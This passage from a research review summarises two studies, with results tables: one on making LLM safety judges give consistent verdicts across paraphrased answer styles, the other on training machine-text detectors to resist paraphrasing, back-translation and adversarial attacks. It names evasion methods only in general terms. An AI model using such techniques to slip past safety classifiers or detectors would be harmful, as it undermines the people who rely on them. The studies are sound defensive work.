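| Verdict on the original answer | Before training | After training | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
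| Confidently unsafe | 47.9% | 23.5% | 6 of 6 |
| Uncertain | 84.6% | 69.9% | 5 of 6 |
| Confidently safe | 18.2% | 16.4% | 3 of 6 |

The gain clearly extended to new styles for answers that the models classified as unsafe, but not reliably for those classified as safe. Some groups may have been very small, since a figure such as 16.67% could come from as few as six answers. The test data was also close to the training data, because both consisted of paraphrases and only the style was new. Pinneri and Louizos acknowledge that the training and test paraphrases may share features introduced by the process that produced them.

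A model can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Using the average score as the target $\hat p$ often produced the fewest changed verdicts, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. Pinneri and Louizos preferred a target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores. With that target, accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate safety dataset with human labels, rose by an average of 1.6 points across the six models. This gain is better evidence of a general improvement than the test on pirate talk.

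In *Increasing the Robustness of the Fine-tuned Multilingual Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Macko, Moro and Srba (2025) changed the training data instead of the loss. They trained a baseline detector of machine-written text on news articles and social-media posts. For the robust version, they added more human writing, along with machine-written articles disguised by paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, or an adversarial attack. The score is the probability that a detector rates a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5.

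| Detector | News, ID | Social media, ID | MIX, OOD | SemEval, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa, baseline | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.550 | 0.831 |
| mDeBERTa, robust training | 0.996 | 0.954 | 0.667 | 0.867 |
| Gemma-2-9b, robust training | 0.991 | 0.956 | 0.890 | 0.945 |

With the same pretrained model, robust training raised the scores on both new datasets but lowered the score on social media by 0.02. MIX is a broad test that combines many existing collections and covers more than 75 text generators. The gain of 0.12 on MIX may still be somewhat too high, because MIX includes news and tweets, which resemble the training data, and because Macko and colleagues used 2,000 examples from it to choose which version of each robust detector to keep.

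Macko and colleagues did not use SemEval to make that choice, and the gain there was 0.04. Replacing mDeBERTa with the much larger Gemma-2-9b raised the SemEval score by a further 0.08, although they also had to fine-tune the larger model differently.
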